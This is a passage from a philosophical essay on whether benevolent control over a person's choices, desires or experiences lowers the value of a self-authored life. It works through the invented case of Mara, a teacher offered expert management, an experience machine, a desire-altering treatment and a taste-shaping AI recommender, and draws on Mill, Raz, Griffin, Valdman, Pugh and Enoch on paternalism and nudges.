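# Whether well-meaning control over our desires and experiences takes value from a life of one's own making

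## What it means to author a life, and how others could tune it

Self-authorship is the extent to which a person's life and character result from her own choices and judgement. Philosophers more often call it personal autonomy, from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and many of them think it makes a life more valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), this view is a product of modern humanism and is central to Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy and John Stuart Mill's liberalism.

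Well-meaning interventions pose a difficulty for this view. Governments steer citizens towards saving, doctors prescribe drugs that lift mood, and recommendation systems learn what their users like and may, over time, change it. Philosophers have imagined machines that go much further. If one of these interventions left a person better off in every other respect, would her life still have lost something because less of it was her own doing?

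### Part authors

Nobody authors the whole of their life. In *Autonomy*, Roessler discusses two everyday thoughts, that a life run by other people's decisions against one's will cannot be a life well lived, and that much of any life (family ties, commitments, situations one stumbles into) was never a matter of choice. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz allowed for this in 1986 by calling the autonomous person a "(part) author" of his life. Arvanitis and Kalliris (2017), in *A Self-Determination Theory account of Self-Authorship*, adopt his idea and describe a self-authored life as one that accords with the principles, values and choices of the person living it. Such a life requires some capacity to plan, a decent range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. The person must also use that capacity, so someone who merely drifts has little self-authorship even if nobody is controlling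 her.

Authoring one's life does not require shutting out other people's influence. Arvanitis and Kalliris draw on self-determination theory, a body of psychological research on motivation. In an early experiment, from 1971, Edward Deci rewarded people for playing with a puzzle they already found interesting, and found that the reward lowered their motivation to do it for its own sake. Arvanitis and Kalliris take from this research the claim that autonomy lies in assenting to outside influences rather than in being free of them, so a woman who willingly relies on her husband's advice is no less autonomous for it.

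That much seems right, but the theory measures autonomy by whether people perceive a choice, feel unpressured, and see themselves as the origin of what they do. Arvanitis and Kalliris expect manipulated people to feel controlled. They probably do when the manipulator is clumsy, but they may not when he is skilled. So we should define self-authorship by where a life came from, and treat the feeling of authorship as fallible evidence of it.

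Autonomy also differs from freedom of action, which is the ability to do what one has decided to do. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the decision are independent and authentic. If an employer had secretly implanted a clerk's ambition for promotion, the clerk might still be free to pursue it. The two ideas are still connected, though. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, argues that autonomy has a practical side as well as a decisional one, because self-governing people must be able to act on what they decide. This is hard to deny for self-authorship, because a life cannot result from choices that never take effect.

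A desire is authentic, roughly, when it is the person's own. Pugh's example is Jane, a drug addict who values her career and her marriage, keeps taking drugs that she knows will destroy both, and feels alienated from what she does each time. She acts on a desire that does not reflect what she really wants. Philosophers disagree about how to test whether a desire is someone's own. Whichever test is right, authentic desires are not enough for authorship, because someone might have them and play no part in whether they come true.

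Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, describes a person in that position. She has no significant options, but her life goes largely as she would like. Following a distinction of Amartya Sen's, Wall adds that she gets things *because* she would have chosen them, given the choice. She is like a diner whose host always orders for her and always orders what she would have picked. Her tastes explain what she is served, but she has no control over it. In a companion case, a person weighs several options and settles on one, then learns that it was the only one open to her. Although she did what she decided to do, Wall thinks she would now feel that her choice had lacked something, since autonomy depends partly on what she could have done had she decided differently.

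These are appeals to intuition, and a committed sceptic can dismiss them. But they show that getting what one wants differs from authoring one's life, whether or not such authorship has any value.

Local autonomy is governing oneself in a particular decision, while global autonomy is living by one's own long-term plans and values. Locally autonomous decisions do not always add up to global autonomy. Pugh imagines someone who wants both to live healthily and to become a gourmand, and who keeps changing her mind about which goal comes first. Each decision may be her own, yet together they stop her from getting anywhere with either plan. Conversely, giving up control of a particular decision can protect a plan that matters more. On Pugh's account, people can revise their plans without losing global autonomy, provided that they are locally autonomous in deciding to revise them.

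### Mara's four offers

In this report, a *controller* is a person, institution or machine that deliberately shapes another person's choices, experiences or desires. The term implies no criticism, and it includes good teachers. A controller is *benevolent* if it aims at the good of the person it controls and is competent enough to achieve it. *Tuning* means deliberately adjusting someone's desires or experiences to make her life go better.

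Most complaints about people who run other people's lives concern self-interest or error. Those are excellent reasons to distrust actual controllers, whatever we conclude about an ideal one. But to ask whether control itself is objectionable, we can imagine a controller with neither fault. Philosophers make a similar stipulation about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences she would most value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets aside any worry that the machine might break down.

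If self-authorship is itself part of a person's good, a fully competent controller would by definition never take away more of it than the exchange was worth. Competence therefore has to cover only the other goods, such as health, pleasure and satisfied desires, to leave open whether control itself takes value from a life.

Mara is an invented person with ordinary problems. She is forty-one and teaches chemistry. She smokes more than she means to, saves too little, and has spent nine years on a novel she may never finish. In one week she receives four offers, each from a benevolent controller. Each would work exactly as described, and she is free to refuse any of them.

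The first comes from a panel of experts who would direct her choices towards goals she already has. They would move money into her pension before she could spend it, keep cigarettes out of her reach and set her writing hours. Her goals would stay the same, but she would no longer decide how to pursue them.

The second offer is a machine that would supply her experiences for the rest of her life. In it she would finish the novel and hear strangers praise it, and she would never know that none of this had happened.

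A treatment could also change her desires, so that she no longer wished to write and keenly wanted the job, friends and quiet evenings she already has. Nothing outside her head would change, but far more of her desires would be satisfied.

The last is an AI assistant, which would suggest what to read, listen to and cook, and sometimes whom to meet. Over several years, its suggestions would shift her tastes towards ones that satisfied her more. She would know in general terms that it worked this way and would accept or ignore each suggestion herself, but she would probably not notice any single change in her tastes.

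The experts act on Mara's choices and leave her desires alone, so they are not tuning her. They reduce her local autonomy over money and cigarettes, but they may well add to her global autonomy, because her health and the novel are long-term plans of her own. The treatment would overturn one of those plans, but through a decision she could make deliberately, with the facts in front of her. With the assistant, it is harder to identify a moment when Mara decides to become someone with different tastes, other than the day she switched it on.

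### What would make her life go better

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers call this kind of value prudential, to distinguish it from moral or aesthetic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting.

A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to, as money is. If self-authorship had only instrumental value, a controller who gave Mara everything it usually leads to would leave her no worse off. So the case against benevolent control as such works only if self-authorship has final value. Mill seems to have thought that it does, since he held that a person's own way of laying out her existence is best because it is her own. Wall adds that this value would be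 "adverbial", meaning that people mostly realise it in how they pursue other things, and few set out to achieve autonomy as such.

What makes a life go well is a separate dispute. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted the answers into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against his scheme and offers a broader one, but Parfit's remains the usual starting point.

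- Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. On this view Mara has no reason of principle to refuse tuning, and the machine may be the best offer of the four.
- Desire theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. It counts against the machine, because Mara wants to write a novel and the machine gives her only the experience of writing one, but its simpler versions look hospitable to the treatment, which closes the gap between her wants and her life from the other end.
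- Objective list theory holds that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Tuning may then cost Mara something even if she ends up delighted, depending on what is on the list and whether self-authorship is one of the items.

Each theory has to say which things are good for people and why. Two philosophers can agree on what is good but disagree about why, and this disagreement matters in practice once tuning is possible. If self-authorship is good for Mara because she wants it, a treatment that removed the want would also remove the good, leaving her no worse off in that respect. Wall assumes instead that self-authorship is good for her whether or not she wants it, though he suspects that valuing autonomy makes it contribute more. On that view, the same treatment would take away both the good and her reason for minding its loss.

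Some philosophers prefer a hybrid view, on which certain goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. This view protects Mara from having something counted as good for her when she neither enjoys nor wants it, but it protects her less from a controller who can change what she enjoys or wants.

### Making a life worse and doing someone wrong

Whether control makes Mara's life worse for her is a separate question from whether it wrongs her. People ordinarily conflate the two when they talk about interference, but the answers can differ.

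Suppose the experts take over her bank account without asking, and ten years later she is healthier, richer and has finished a book. They may have made her life better, all things considered, and still have wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes paternalism as interference with a person's actions or knowledge, against her will, for her own good. On this account, interfering involves judging that she cannot decide for herself how to pursue that good, which denies her some of the respect that people owe one another, even if the interference is justified. Many people take the same view of a doctor who overrides a patient's autonomous refusal of life-saving treatment, although the treatment would plainly serve the patient's interests.

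A person can also lack an autonomous life without having been wronged. Wall borrows Raz's case of a man who falls into a pit through bad luck and cannot lead his life on his own terms there. Consent may produce a less obvious case. Wall points out that an autonomously chosen life need not be an autonomous one. Mill believed that women entered Mormon polygamous marriages freely, but he still compared what followed to chains. If Mara knowingly chooses to enter the machine, she may have no complaint against its makers, but her life inside could still contain very little of her own making.

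So a theory of what is good for Mara does not directly imply anything about what others may do to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being notes that someone could consistently hold a highly elitist view of the good life and a strict liberalism that forbids all paternalistic interference.

The word "value" is also ambiguous. Some philosophers treat autonomy as a form of personal excellence, which might make a life more admirable without making it better for the person living it. The offers could then make Mara's life less valuable in that sense while leaving her well-being unchanged or even raising it. Someone who feels that a tuned life is a lesser life may be responding to this loss and not to any harm to Mara, but we can't tell which from the feeling alone.

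## Why a life of one's own making might be worth more

### Mill and the good path

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), calls individuality one of the elements of well-being. He means, roughly, a character that a person has developed through her own choices. He was criticizing custom, but much of his criticism would apply to any other guide to how to live.

Mill makes three objections to relying on custom. The people whose experience produced a custom may have seen too little, or misread what they saw. The custom may be sound but not suit the person following it. And even if it is sound and suits her, following it merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop her. She makes no choice, and so gets no practice in judging or wanting what is best. Mill compares our mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use.

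A competent controller can answer the complaints about narrow experience and poor fit, as well as Mill's best-known comparison. Mill says that a man cannot get a coat or a pair of boots to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is no easier to fit than a coat. This is a good argument against giving everyone the same life. But made-to-measure boots do fit, and a benevolent controller could likewise fit a life to each person.

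So Mill's case against such a controller rests on the complaint that it leaves people's faculties unexercised. He grants that a person might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using observation, judgement or self-control, but he asks what that person's comparative worth as a human being would be. He then imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try lawsuits and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange the men and women of his day for them, even though he believes those people are stunted.

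"Worth as a human being" sounds more like excellence than well-being. Mill thinks the two go together, since he says that people become more valuable to themselves as their individuality develops. But his example of the machines doesn't support this, because nobody in it is living a worse life. The people have gone, and the machines presumably have no lives that could go well or badly.

Using one's faculties is also different from running one's life. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others*, a critique of arguments for autonomy based on our reluctance to let others choose for us, states that exercising one's rational capacities is a mental activity that needs no real choice among available options, so even slaves can do it. A controller who wanted to keep Mara's mind in shape could give her hard chemistry problems and leave the decisions about her life to the experts.

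Mill could fairly reply that he also cares about moral preference and firmness of will, and that nobody can practise sticking to her decisions if none of them takes effect. But then choosing is valuable as training, and if some other training produced the same character, the argument would give us no reason to object to it.

Mill goes further when he says that a person's own way of laying out her existence is best because it is her own. This sounds like a claim about final value, but his next argument, that boots have to fit the person who wears them, supports only the weaker claim that different people need different lives.

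Mill is more helpful on which kinds of control to worry about. He says a person has a character if her desires and impulses express her own nature as she has cultivated it. Someone whose desires are not her own has no more character than a steam engine. He calls anything that crushes individuality despotism, but says even despotism does not do its worst while individuality survives. By this standard, a panel that moved Mara's money and hid her cigarettes might do her less damage than a treatment that removed her wish to write, even though the panel would interfere with her far more often.

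### Raz's conditions

For Raz, someone can be part author of their life without Mill's energy or eccentricity. Colburn quotes Raz's description of autonomy as an "ideal of self-creation", meaning that people should have some control over their destinies through the decisions they make over a lifetime. Raz's conditions for autonomy are the ability to plan, adequate options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

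A person can face momentous choices and still lack adequate options. Besides the man in the pit, whose only choices are trivial, Raz describes a woman on a small desert island who is constantly hunted by a fierce animal. Her choices are momentous, but they are all about how to avoid being eaten. Neither person can shape a life out of the choices available.

More options are not always better. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some options tempt people away from plans they would rather keep, as the sirens' song would have tempted Ulysses. People also need to be able to close options off, as they do when they marry. And a wide choice of worthwhile careers does not increase the autonomy of someone who sees no point in any of them. A controller could therefore improve Mara's options by removing one, perhaps cigarettes.

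The condition of independence is harder for a controller to meet. Wall asks us to imagine someone whose mind is in perfect order, but whose surroundings have been arranged by a manipulator to steer how he uses it. He might reflect carefully and have plenty of options, yet he would be living on the manipulator's terms.

A hedonist could accept all these conditions as a description of self-authorship and still deny that it has any value beyond the happiness it brings.

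### The personal despot

The philosopher James Griffin considers an offer from someone who would act as his personal despot. Even if he were convinced that the despot would produce better experiences for him than he produces for himself, he writes, "I shall want to go on being my own master." Pugh calls the reasoning behind this remark the personal despot argument, and defends it. We can set it out as follows:

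1. A wise and benevolent despot could give a person more of the other goods in life than she would get by running it herself.
2. She would still judge the life under the despot to be worse for her.
3. The best explanation of this judgement is that directing one's own life has final value.
4. So directing one's own life has final value.

Pugh argues against hedonists, who have their own explanation for why people prize autonomy. Hedonists say that people usually end up happier if they make their own decisions, because they know their own feelings and circumstances better than anyone else does. Mill thought much the same about what ordinary people know, though Pugh doubts that he valued autonomy only as a means to happiness.

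Pugh replies that people often misjudge what will make them happy. For example, a young man rejects his parents' advice and goes into finance, expecting to enjoy it, but years later he regrets both the career and the family life he gave up for it. Pugh admits that this does not refute the hedonist. Perhaps most people judge better than the young man did, and his autonomy had no value for him.

The despot case is a stronger challenge to hedonism because life under the despot is happier by stipulation. If we still think it is the worse life, we must be valuing something besides happiness.

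Refusing Griffin's despot may not show that autonomy matters, because he offers only better experiences. Someone might refuse because she expected to learn less under his rule, achieve less or have shallower friendships. Her refusal would be a problem for hedonism, but it wouldn't be evidence for the value of autonomy. To test whether autonomy itself matters, we would have to suppose that the despot supplies those goods as well. It isn't clear that he can, because some goods consist partly in doing the thing oneself. If he decided what happened in every chapter of Mara's novel, she would get a finished manuscript but miss most of the achievement.

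He could choose not to interfere with the novel, but then she would be in charge of a good part of her life. Or he could compensate her with better health and more agreeable company, but then the two lives would differ in more than who ran them, and a reader might prefer the self-run life only because it includes the novel.

There may also be no single best life for a despot to find. Wall assumes what Robert Nozick called "creative pluralism", the view that there are many objective goods and often no correct ranking of the ways to combine them. If there is no correct ranking between a life rich in friendship and a life rich in music, even the wisest despot would have no grounds for picking one of them for Mara. Nozick thought that people express their individuality in choices where no such ranking exists. This limits what superior wisdom can achieve, but it does not show that Mara's own choice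 would add anything, because a despot who tossed a coin would do just as well at securing the other goods.

### Fear, resentment and the value of choice

When we judge that life under the despot is worse, we may be responding to real despots rather than the one Griffin describes. Real despots have usually given people good reason to dislike being ruled, and a hedonist can say that this dislike is so useful that it persists even when a philosopher assures us that Griffin's despot is harmless.

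We can remove the fear by putting the despot in the past. Suppose Mara learns at eighty that a secret benefactor, now dead, arranged her job, her marriage and the town she lived in. He always chose well. She has nothing left to fear from him, but many people in her position would still find this unwelcome news about how their lives had gone.

Resentment could explain their reaction. The benefactor deceived her and made decisions he had no right to make, and he may have wronged her even if he made her life better. To test this, we can imagine that nobody arranged anything, and that a run of accidents left her with one job she could get, one man she could marry and one town she could live in, all of which happened to suit her. If she finds this news just as unwelcome, she minds having had no choice. If she finds it much easier to accept, she was mostly objecting to the benefactor.

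That objection would fit a rival account of what is wrong with despots. In *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) separates several ideas that philosophers call autonomy, including self-governance, having attitudes that are truly one's own, and independence from other people. Some of the philosophers Knutzen cites hold that autonomy is something like not being subject to anyone else's will. On this view, someone with a kind master still lacks autonomy. The view explains Griffin's refusal at least as well as the value of self-direction does. But being in someone's power is a relation between two people, and we can object to it as unjust without supposing it makes the subordinate's life go worse.

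The life of lucky accidents does seem to lack something, though less than the life the benefactor arranged. This is some evidence that choice has final value. It also suggests that the example of the despot makes this value look greater than it is, since we are partly reacting to the idea of being ruled.

*Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* raises a different objection, to inferring from people's reluctance to delegate choices that making their own has value. Whatever values people cite to explain this reluctance, they can pursue them in matters where they choose as well as anyone else. Mara could exercise her judgement in the classroom, where she knows more than the experts, and let them manage her pension. People already delegate a good deal. Mikhail Valdman, who imagines handing all one's decisions to a committee of experts, points out that we often let others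 organise our finances.

This objection succeeds against any value that a person can realise equally well in any part of her life. It has less force if the value lies in the shape of her whole life. If other people had decided a teacher's marriage and career, complete control over her lesson plans could not make up for it.

### People who do not want to be their own masters

Griffin wants to remain his own master, but some people do not. Knutzen discusses Tom Hill's example of a wife devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. No law compels her, and she is proud of how she lives. Some philosophers count her as autonomous because she freely chooses to defer, while others think deference this deep is a defect in her autonomy.

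If the wife in Hill's example received the despot's offer, she might well judge that life under him would be better for her. The personal despot argument would then not work in her case. Whether she would still lose something by accepting depends on whether autonomy is good only for those who want it.

Griffin, whose own theory appeals to informed desires, treats autonomy as the object of a central human desire. John Finnis instead lists something close to autonomy, which he calls "practical reasonableness", among his objective goods. Pugh also favours objective value, because he rejects the general view that desires by themselves give us reasons.

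The example of the despot doesn't help us decide between these accounts, because someone who wants to be her own master would turn him down on either account. To decide whether Hill's wife is losing anything, we need a different argument, such as Pugh's claim about reasons.

Mill believes that individuality is part of everyone's well-being, but when he addresses people who do not desire liberty, he sets this aside and tells them what they stand to gain from other people's use of it. They might learn something from more original characters, for instance. He also has a darker explanation of their indifference, which is that people who never follow their own nature end up with no nature to follow. If he is right, not wanting autonomy may sometimes be a result of this damage, so we can't treat it as proof that no damage has occurred.

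The value of autonomy might also depend on the society a person lives in. Raz thought that in a society that leaves work, marriage and home to individual choice, nobody can prosper without being autonomous, whatever they think of autonomy. Pugh accepts that communities that reject autonomy can have goods such as family unity and dignity, and that these goods may exist partly because their members have so little autonomy.

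Mara lives in the kind of society Raz had in mind. She cannot avoid the need for self-direction by ceasing to care about it, because someone still has to choose her job and home. But it does not follow from this alone that Mara must be the one to choose. A despot could choose for her, and to explain what would be missing, we need an account of what choosing for herself adds.

### What choosing adds

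In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), Thomas Hurka thinks that it is good in itself to carry out intentions that determine how things are, and that a person carries out more of them by choosing among options. For example, one nurse might have picked nursing from ten careers open to her, while another had no alternative. Both made it the case that they are nurses, but only the first also made it the case that she is not a teacher, a plumber or anything else she might have been, because circumstances had already ruled those out for the second.

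Hurka's account would explain what is missing from the life of the diner whose host always orders what she would have picked. She gets the right food, but she has turned nothing down. It would also explain why Mara might regret a life of lucky accidents, even though nobody dominated her. Because Hurka bases the value of choosing on what choosers bring about, that value does not depend on whether they care about autonomy.

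However, counting rejected options gives too much weight to trivial choices. Someone who chooses among a hundred almost identical toothpastes rejects ninety-nine of them, but her life is hardly richer than that of someone who chooses between two careers. We could count only options that differ in important ways. But then much of the value seems to come from the importance of what the person decides, and we would need to explain why deciding important matters oneself is good.

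Hurka's account also provides a weaker objection to a tactful despot. Suppose the despot removes the careers that would make Mara miserable and leaves her ten good ones. She can still choose one and reject nine, so she keeps nearly everything Hurka values. She loses only the responsibility for having avoided the bad ones.

### Adding, amplifying and making possible

Suppose that self-authorship does have final value. It could contribute to a life in at least three ways:

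- It might *add* to the value of a life, as one good among others.
- It might be a *condition* of that value, so that the other goods count for nothing, or for much less, without enough of it.
- It might *amplify* other goods, so that a friendship or a career is worth more to a person if it is the result of her own choices.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Let *a* be the degree of authorship in a life, from 0 to 1, and let W be the value of all its other goods. If Mara runs her own life, W is 60 and *a* is 0.9, but if the despot runs it, W is 80 and *a* is 0.1.

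| How authorship counts | Value of the life | Run by Mara | Run by the despot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a little | W + 20*a* | 78 | 82 |
| Adds more | W + 30*a* | 87 | 83 |
| Is a condition | W if *a* is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Amplifies | W × (1 + 0.5*a*) | 87 | 84 |

Authorship has final value in both versions of addition, but they give different answers to whether Mara should accept the despot. The answer changes when the weight on *a* reaches 25. Below that, she would be better off under the despot, although she would give up something good for its own sake.

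So the conclusion of the personal despot argument does not by itself give anyone a reason, all things considered, to refuse a despot. Even with the larger weight, Mara should accept a despot who could raise W above 84. The argument also doesn't need a premise as strong as the second step I set out above. It would be enough to judge that life under the despot lacked something.

If authorship is a condition of value, no such improvement could ever be enough. This would be the most secure ground for refusing control, but it is hard to believe, because it implies that a life worth 80 becomes worthless when *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.49. Pugh thinks that a life under the despot would be severely impoverished, but that its pleasures would still have some value for the person who had them, even without autonomy. The pleasures of small children surely have some value too.

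The condition is more plausible if its threshold is low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ideal autonomy, which is something to aspire to, from basic autonomy, which requires only being a responsible, independent person who can speak for herself. Some goods may well require the basic kind. For example, a person who was responsible for nothing she did probably could not have achievements of her own. But Mara might keep basic autonomy under many kinds of control, so a low threshold would rule out fewer of them.

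Pugh combines addition with amplification. He thinks that living a life of one's own is good for its own sake, and that other goods contribute more when they belong to such a life, because the person herself can then be said to have realised them. In the example, amplification gives almost the same result as the larger addition, but the two differ on how much value control takes away. If adding 30*a* is right, a drop in authorship from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the value of any life by 24 points. If amplification is right, the same drop lowers it by 40 per cent of W, which is 32 points when W is 80 and only 4 when W is 10. The better a person's life was otherwise going, the more she would then lose by accepting control.

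These proposals also differ over people who use their autonomy badly. Pugh imagines Paul, who enjoys hurting people and has built his idea of himself around it. Paul's autonomy may make the situation worse and Paul more blameworthy, but Pugh sees no compelling reason to think that it makes Paul himself worse off. Under simple addition, Paul would get credit for the full value of his authorship. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of what is good, so he would give Paul no credit. If Raz is right, the despot has an easier case to make to people who are running their lives badly, because the authorship they would give up is worth less.

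Control can also increase authorship. Suppose that addiction keeps W at 50 and *a* at 0.4 for Jane, the reluctant addict, and that locking away the drugs would raise *a* to 0.6 without changing W. The value of her life would rise from 62 to 68 if we add 30*a*, from 60 to 65 if authorship amplifies value, and from 0 to 50 if authorship is a condition of value. So the view that most firmly rules out Mara's accepting the despot also gives Jane the strongest reason to hand over the key.

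## Paternalism that steers choices but leaves values alone

### Valdman's committee

Griffin's despot promises better experiences and is free to change what his subject cares about to deliver them. The experts behind Mara's first offer only pursue the goals she already has.

Mikhail Valdman's article "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010) extends that job to a whole life. You may give the final say over what you do to a committee of experts, who are better than you at working out how to achieve your goals and live by your values. In Pugh's example, David has two courses open to him, and only one will get him what he wants. The committee steps in only if he is about to take the other, and it never asks whether what he wants is worth wanting.

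Valdman thinks we should prefer the committee to governing ourselves, which challenges the personal despot argument. People who turn a despot down might be defending their power to decide for themselves, or they might want their lives to reflect their own deepest goals and values. The despot threatens both, so we can't tell from their refusal which they value. The committee takes away the power to decide but makes sure the result reflects the person's own values. Anyone who would happily accept it presumably never cared much about deciding for its own sake.

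Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, has names for what Valdman pulls apart. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over what one does, and *non-alienation* is shaping one's life by one's deep commitments. His example is a man who is committed to a diet but weak in the presence of dessert. With one case added (the host), the possibilities look like this:

| | The outcome fits his commitments | The outcome goes against them |
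|---|---|---|
| He has the final say | He leaves the dessert | He gives in and eats it |
| Someone else has the final say | His son takes it away | His host forces it on him |

Valdman's committee does constantly, and about everything, what the son does about dessert. Enoch thinks the son takes something of value from his father even while helping him keep to his diet, and he rejects Valdman's view that having the final say is worth nothing in itself. The father may well protest, but he may be objecting to his son's high-handedness in confiscating the dessert rather than to losing the final say.

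People delegate some decisions without any sense of loss. Patients tell their doctors to do whatever they think best, and Pugh regards this as a way of exercising autonomy, since the patient may trust the doctor to serve her values better than she could. In a draft he circulated with his paper on nudging, Enoch says much the same about his retirement savings, where all he wants is the right answer. He thinks choosing a romantic partner is different, because it also matters who makes that choice.

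Many people would agree with him, but it is easier to agree when we imagine the choice turning out well. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* describes a woman who refuses to let experts choose her husband and her career. She keeps looking for a partner but never finds a suitable one, though a couple of times she thinks she has. If she had married happily, it would be easier to say what she gained by choosing for herself.

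### The pianist

Pugh has two replies to Valdman. The first concerns someone who wants to play Rachmaninov's second piano concerto. If she only wants to hit the right keys in the right order, it needn't matter how she gets the skill. She could download it, if that were possible, and still have what she wanted. But if she wants to play the concerto according to her own interpretation, she has to decide for herself which phrases to bring out and how hard to press the keys. A committee could improve her technique, but if it also made the musical decisions, she would not have achieved her goal.

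Pugh borrows a distinction from Rob Goodman to explain this. An *outcome good*, such as financial security, is the same however one gets it. A *process good* lies partly in doing the thing oneself. Valdman's examples of painless delegation all involve outcome goods, so they don't show that we could delegate everything.

This is correct, but Valdman can accommodate it. His committee serves the pianist's values, and one of the things she values is interpreting the music herself, so a competent committee would find her a good teacher and then leave her alone. Similarly, Mara's experts could manage her pension and lock up her cigarettes without interfering with her novel. Pugh allows for this amendment, and rightly points out that many ordinary goals involve process goods. Raising a child and being a friend are two examples. A committee that stayed out of all such activities would have much less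 to do than Valdman suggests.

What Mara still has, though, is hers because of what novels and friendships are like. The pianist example does not show that running one's own life is valuable where only the outcome matters. It also does not show that everyone loses by delegating, since a player who wants only the right notes loses nothing. To reach the stronger conclusion, we would have to say that a whole life is a process good, even for people who would gladly let someone else run theirs. That may be true, but it is what Valdman denies.

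### Whose plans, and who decides

Pugh's other reply is that the committee, like Mara's experts, restricts local autonomy for the sake of global autonomy. Pugh argues that if we would accept the committee, it is because we care about living by our own plans, which is a kind of autonomy. The case then shows that the two kinds of autonomy can conflict and that we often rank the global kind higher, but it doesn't show that autonomy has no final value.

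This works as a defence of autonomy's final value, but it concedes a great deal. Valdman never denied that living by one's own values matters. Pugh uses "autonomy" to mean what Valdman's committee is best at providing, so anyone who values autonomy in this sense has a reason to sign up. Under the committee, Mara has about as much self-authorship as the diner whose host always orders what she would have picked, because Mara's values explain the state of her pension but her judgement played no part in it.

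Another difficulty is that the committee needs to know what Mara's values are, and people often find that out by making decisions. She might sincerely tell the committee that her novel comes first, then have to choose one Saturday between finishing a chapter and visiting a friend in hospital, and discover that it doesn't. If the committee had made that choice for her, using the ranking she gave, she would have gone on believing in a ranking that was wrong. The committee could avoid this by consulting her whenever her goals conflicted, but then she would be making many of the decisions again. Or it could arrange for her to have whatever experiences would correct her ranking, but then it would be deciding how her values developed and no longer leaving them alone.

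This is partly a point about competence. An ideal committee could perhaps read Mara's values from her brain, but for any other committee, the line between steering someone's choices and shaping their values is less firm than the thought experiment requires.

### Weak and strong paternalism

Some philosophers recommend to governments what Valdman recommends to individuals. *Weak paternalism* interferes with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. *Strong paternalism* interferes with people's ends when they are mistaken in thinking them good. Pugh illustrates the difference with two overweight men. Fred wants to lose weight, but he buys unproven products from the internet, eats badly and refuses to exercise. Grant knows the risks and values the pleasures of food more than his health. A weak paternalist might restrict unhealthy food for Fred's sake, but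 only a strong paternalist would restrict it for Grant's sake.

"Weak" here describes what the interference overrides, so weak paternalism can still be forceful. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly defends coercion for the sake of people's own ends. She cites psychological research suggesting that people are too optimistic about their prospects and give too little weight to the distant future, and so regularly defeat their own long-term aims. She would let the state prevent such choices if the law served those aims, worked, and did more good than harm, and if no less burdensome measure would work as well. She thinks a ban on cigarettes would meet these conditions. She denies that such laws insult people by treating them as fallible reasoners, because people are fallible.

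One objection is that legislators and their advisers are fallible too. Blumenthal, in *Expert Paternalism*, accepts that experts can have similar biases but maintains that they still make better decisions than laypeople. He also doubts that people will learn from their mistakes if left alone, since they are often not motivated to. He may well be right about pension funds, but someone who knows all about them has no special knowledge of how much Mara should sacrifice at forty-one to be comfortable at eighty.

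Pugh accepts weak paternalism within narrow limits. The goal must be an outcome good, the interference must not infringe a right the person has kept, and we must know that it will promote her own goals. Actual policies will seldom meet the last condition, because they are blunt and reasonable people weigh the same goods differently. Pugh also warns of "back-door perfectionism". Perfectionism is the view that the state may promote particular ideals of a good life. The back-door kind occurs when officials impose a disputed ideal, such as putting health before pleasure, and describe this as helping people achieve their own ends.

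Mara's cigarettes show how easily this can happen. Suppose she means to smoke a little, perhaps three a day, but smokes more. Experts loyal to her ends would make sure she got three. If they threw away the whole packet, they would be imposing an end of their own, though they could truthfully say that she wants to be healthy and that they were helping her. Grant presumably wants to be healthy too, but he wants his dinner more. If we describe people's ends vaguely enough, almost any interference with their priorities will look like help with the means.

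Conly can reply that many smokers wish they had never started, and that a ban would give them what they want. But the ban would also apply to contented smokers, and for them it would be strong paternalism. A single law will usually be weak paternalism for some of the people it covers and strong paternalism for others. Mara's panel avoids this criticism only because it deals with one person and, by stipulation, knows her well.

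### Nudges

Conly thinks that nudges manipulate people and still let many of them choose badly. A nudge changes the circumstances of a choice in a way that predictably affects what people do, without forcing them or removing any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in *Nudge* (2008). For example, an employer can enrol everyone in a pension scheme and let them leave by ticking a box, knowing that people tend to stay with the default. A cafeteria can put the salads at eye level and the chips lower down.

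Researchers dispute whether nudges work as well as their supporters have claimed. In 2022, Maier and colleagues reported finding no evidence that nudges work after adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Enoch wants to know what could be wrong with a successful nudge, so he assumes that well-designed ones work.

Enoch finds this surprisingly hard to say. Suppose a man keeps kosher but is weak-willed when he sees bacon. The owner of his cafeteria knows this and puts the bacon away from eye level. The man can still have it at no extra cost, so he keeps his sovereignty. He goes without it, as his deep commitments require, so he isn't alienated either. Yet Enoch thinks the man's choice falls short of full autonomy.

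His explanation depends on an analogy with knowledge. If a skilled archer shoots well but hits the bullseye by a fluke, we don't credit the hit to her skill. Beliefs can be true by luck in a similar way. Suppose a traveller reads the time from a station clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. His belief is sensibly formed and true, but he does not know what time it is. Some philosophers conclude that knowledge requires reaching the truth *because* one has used one's intellectual abilities well.

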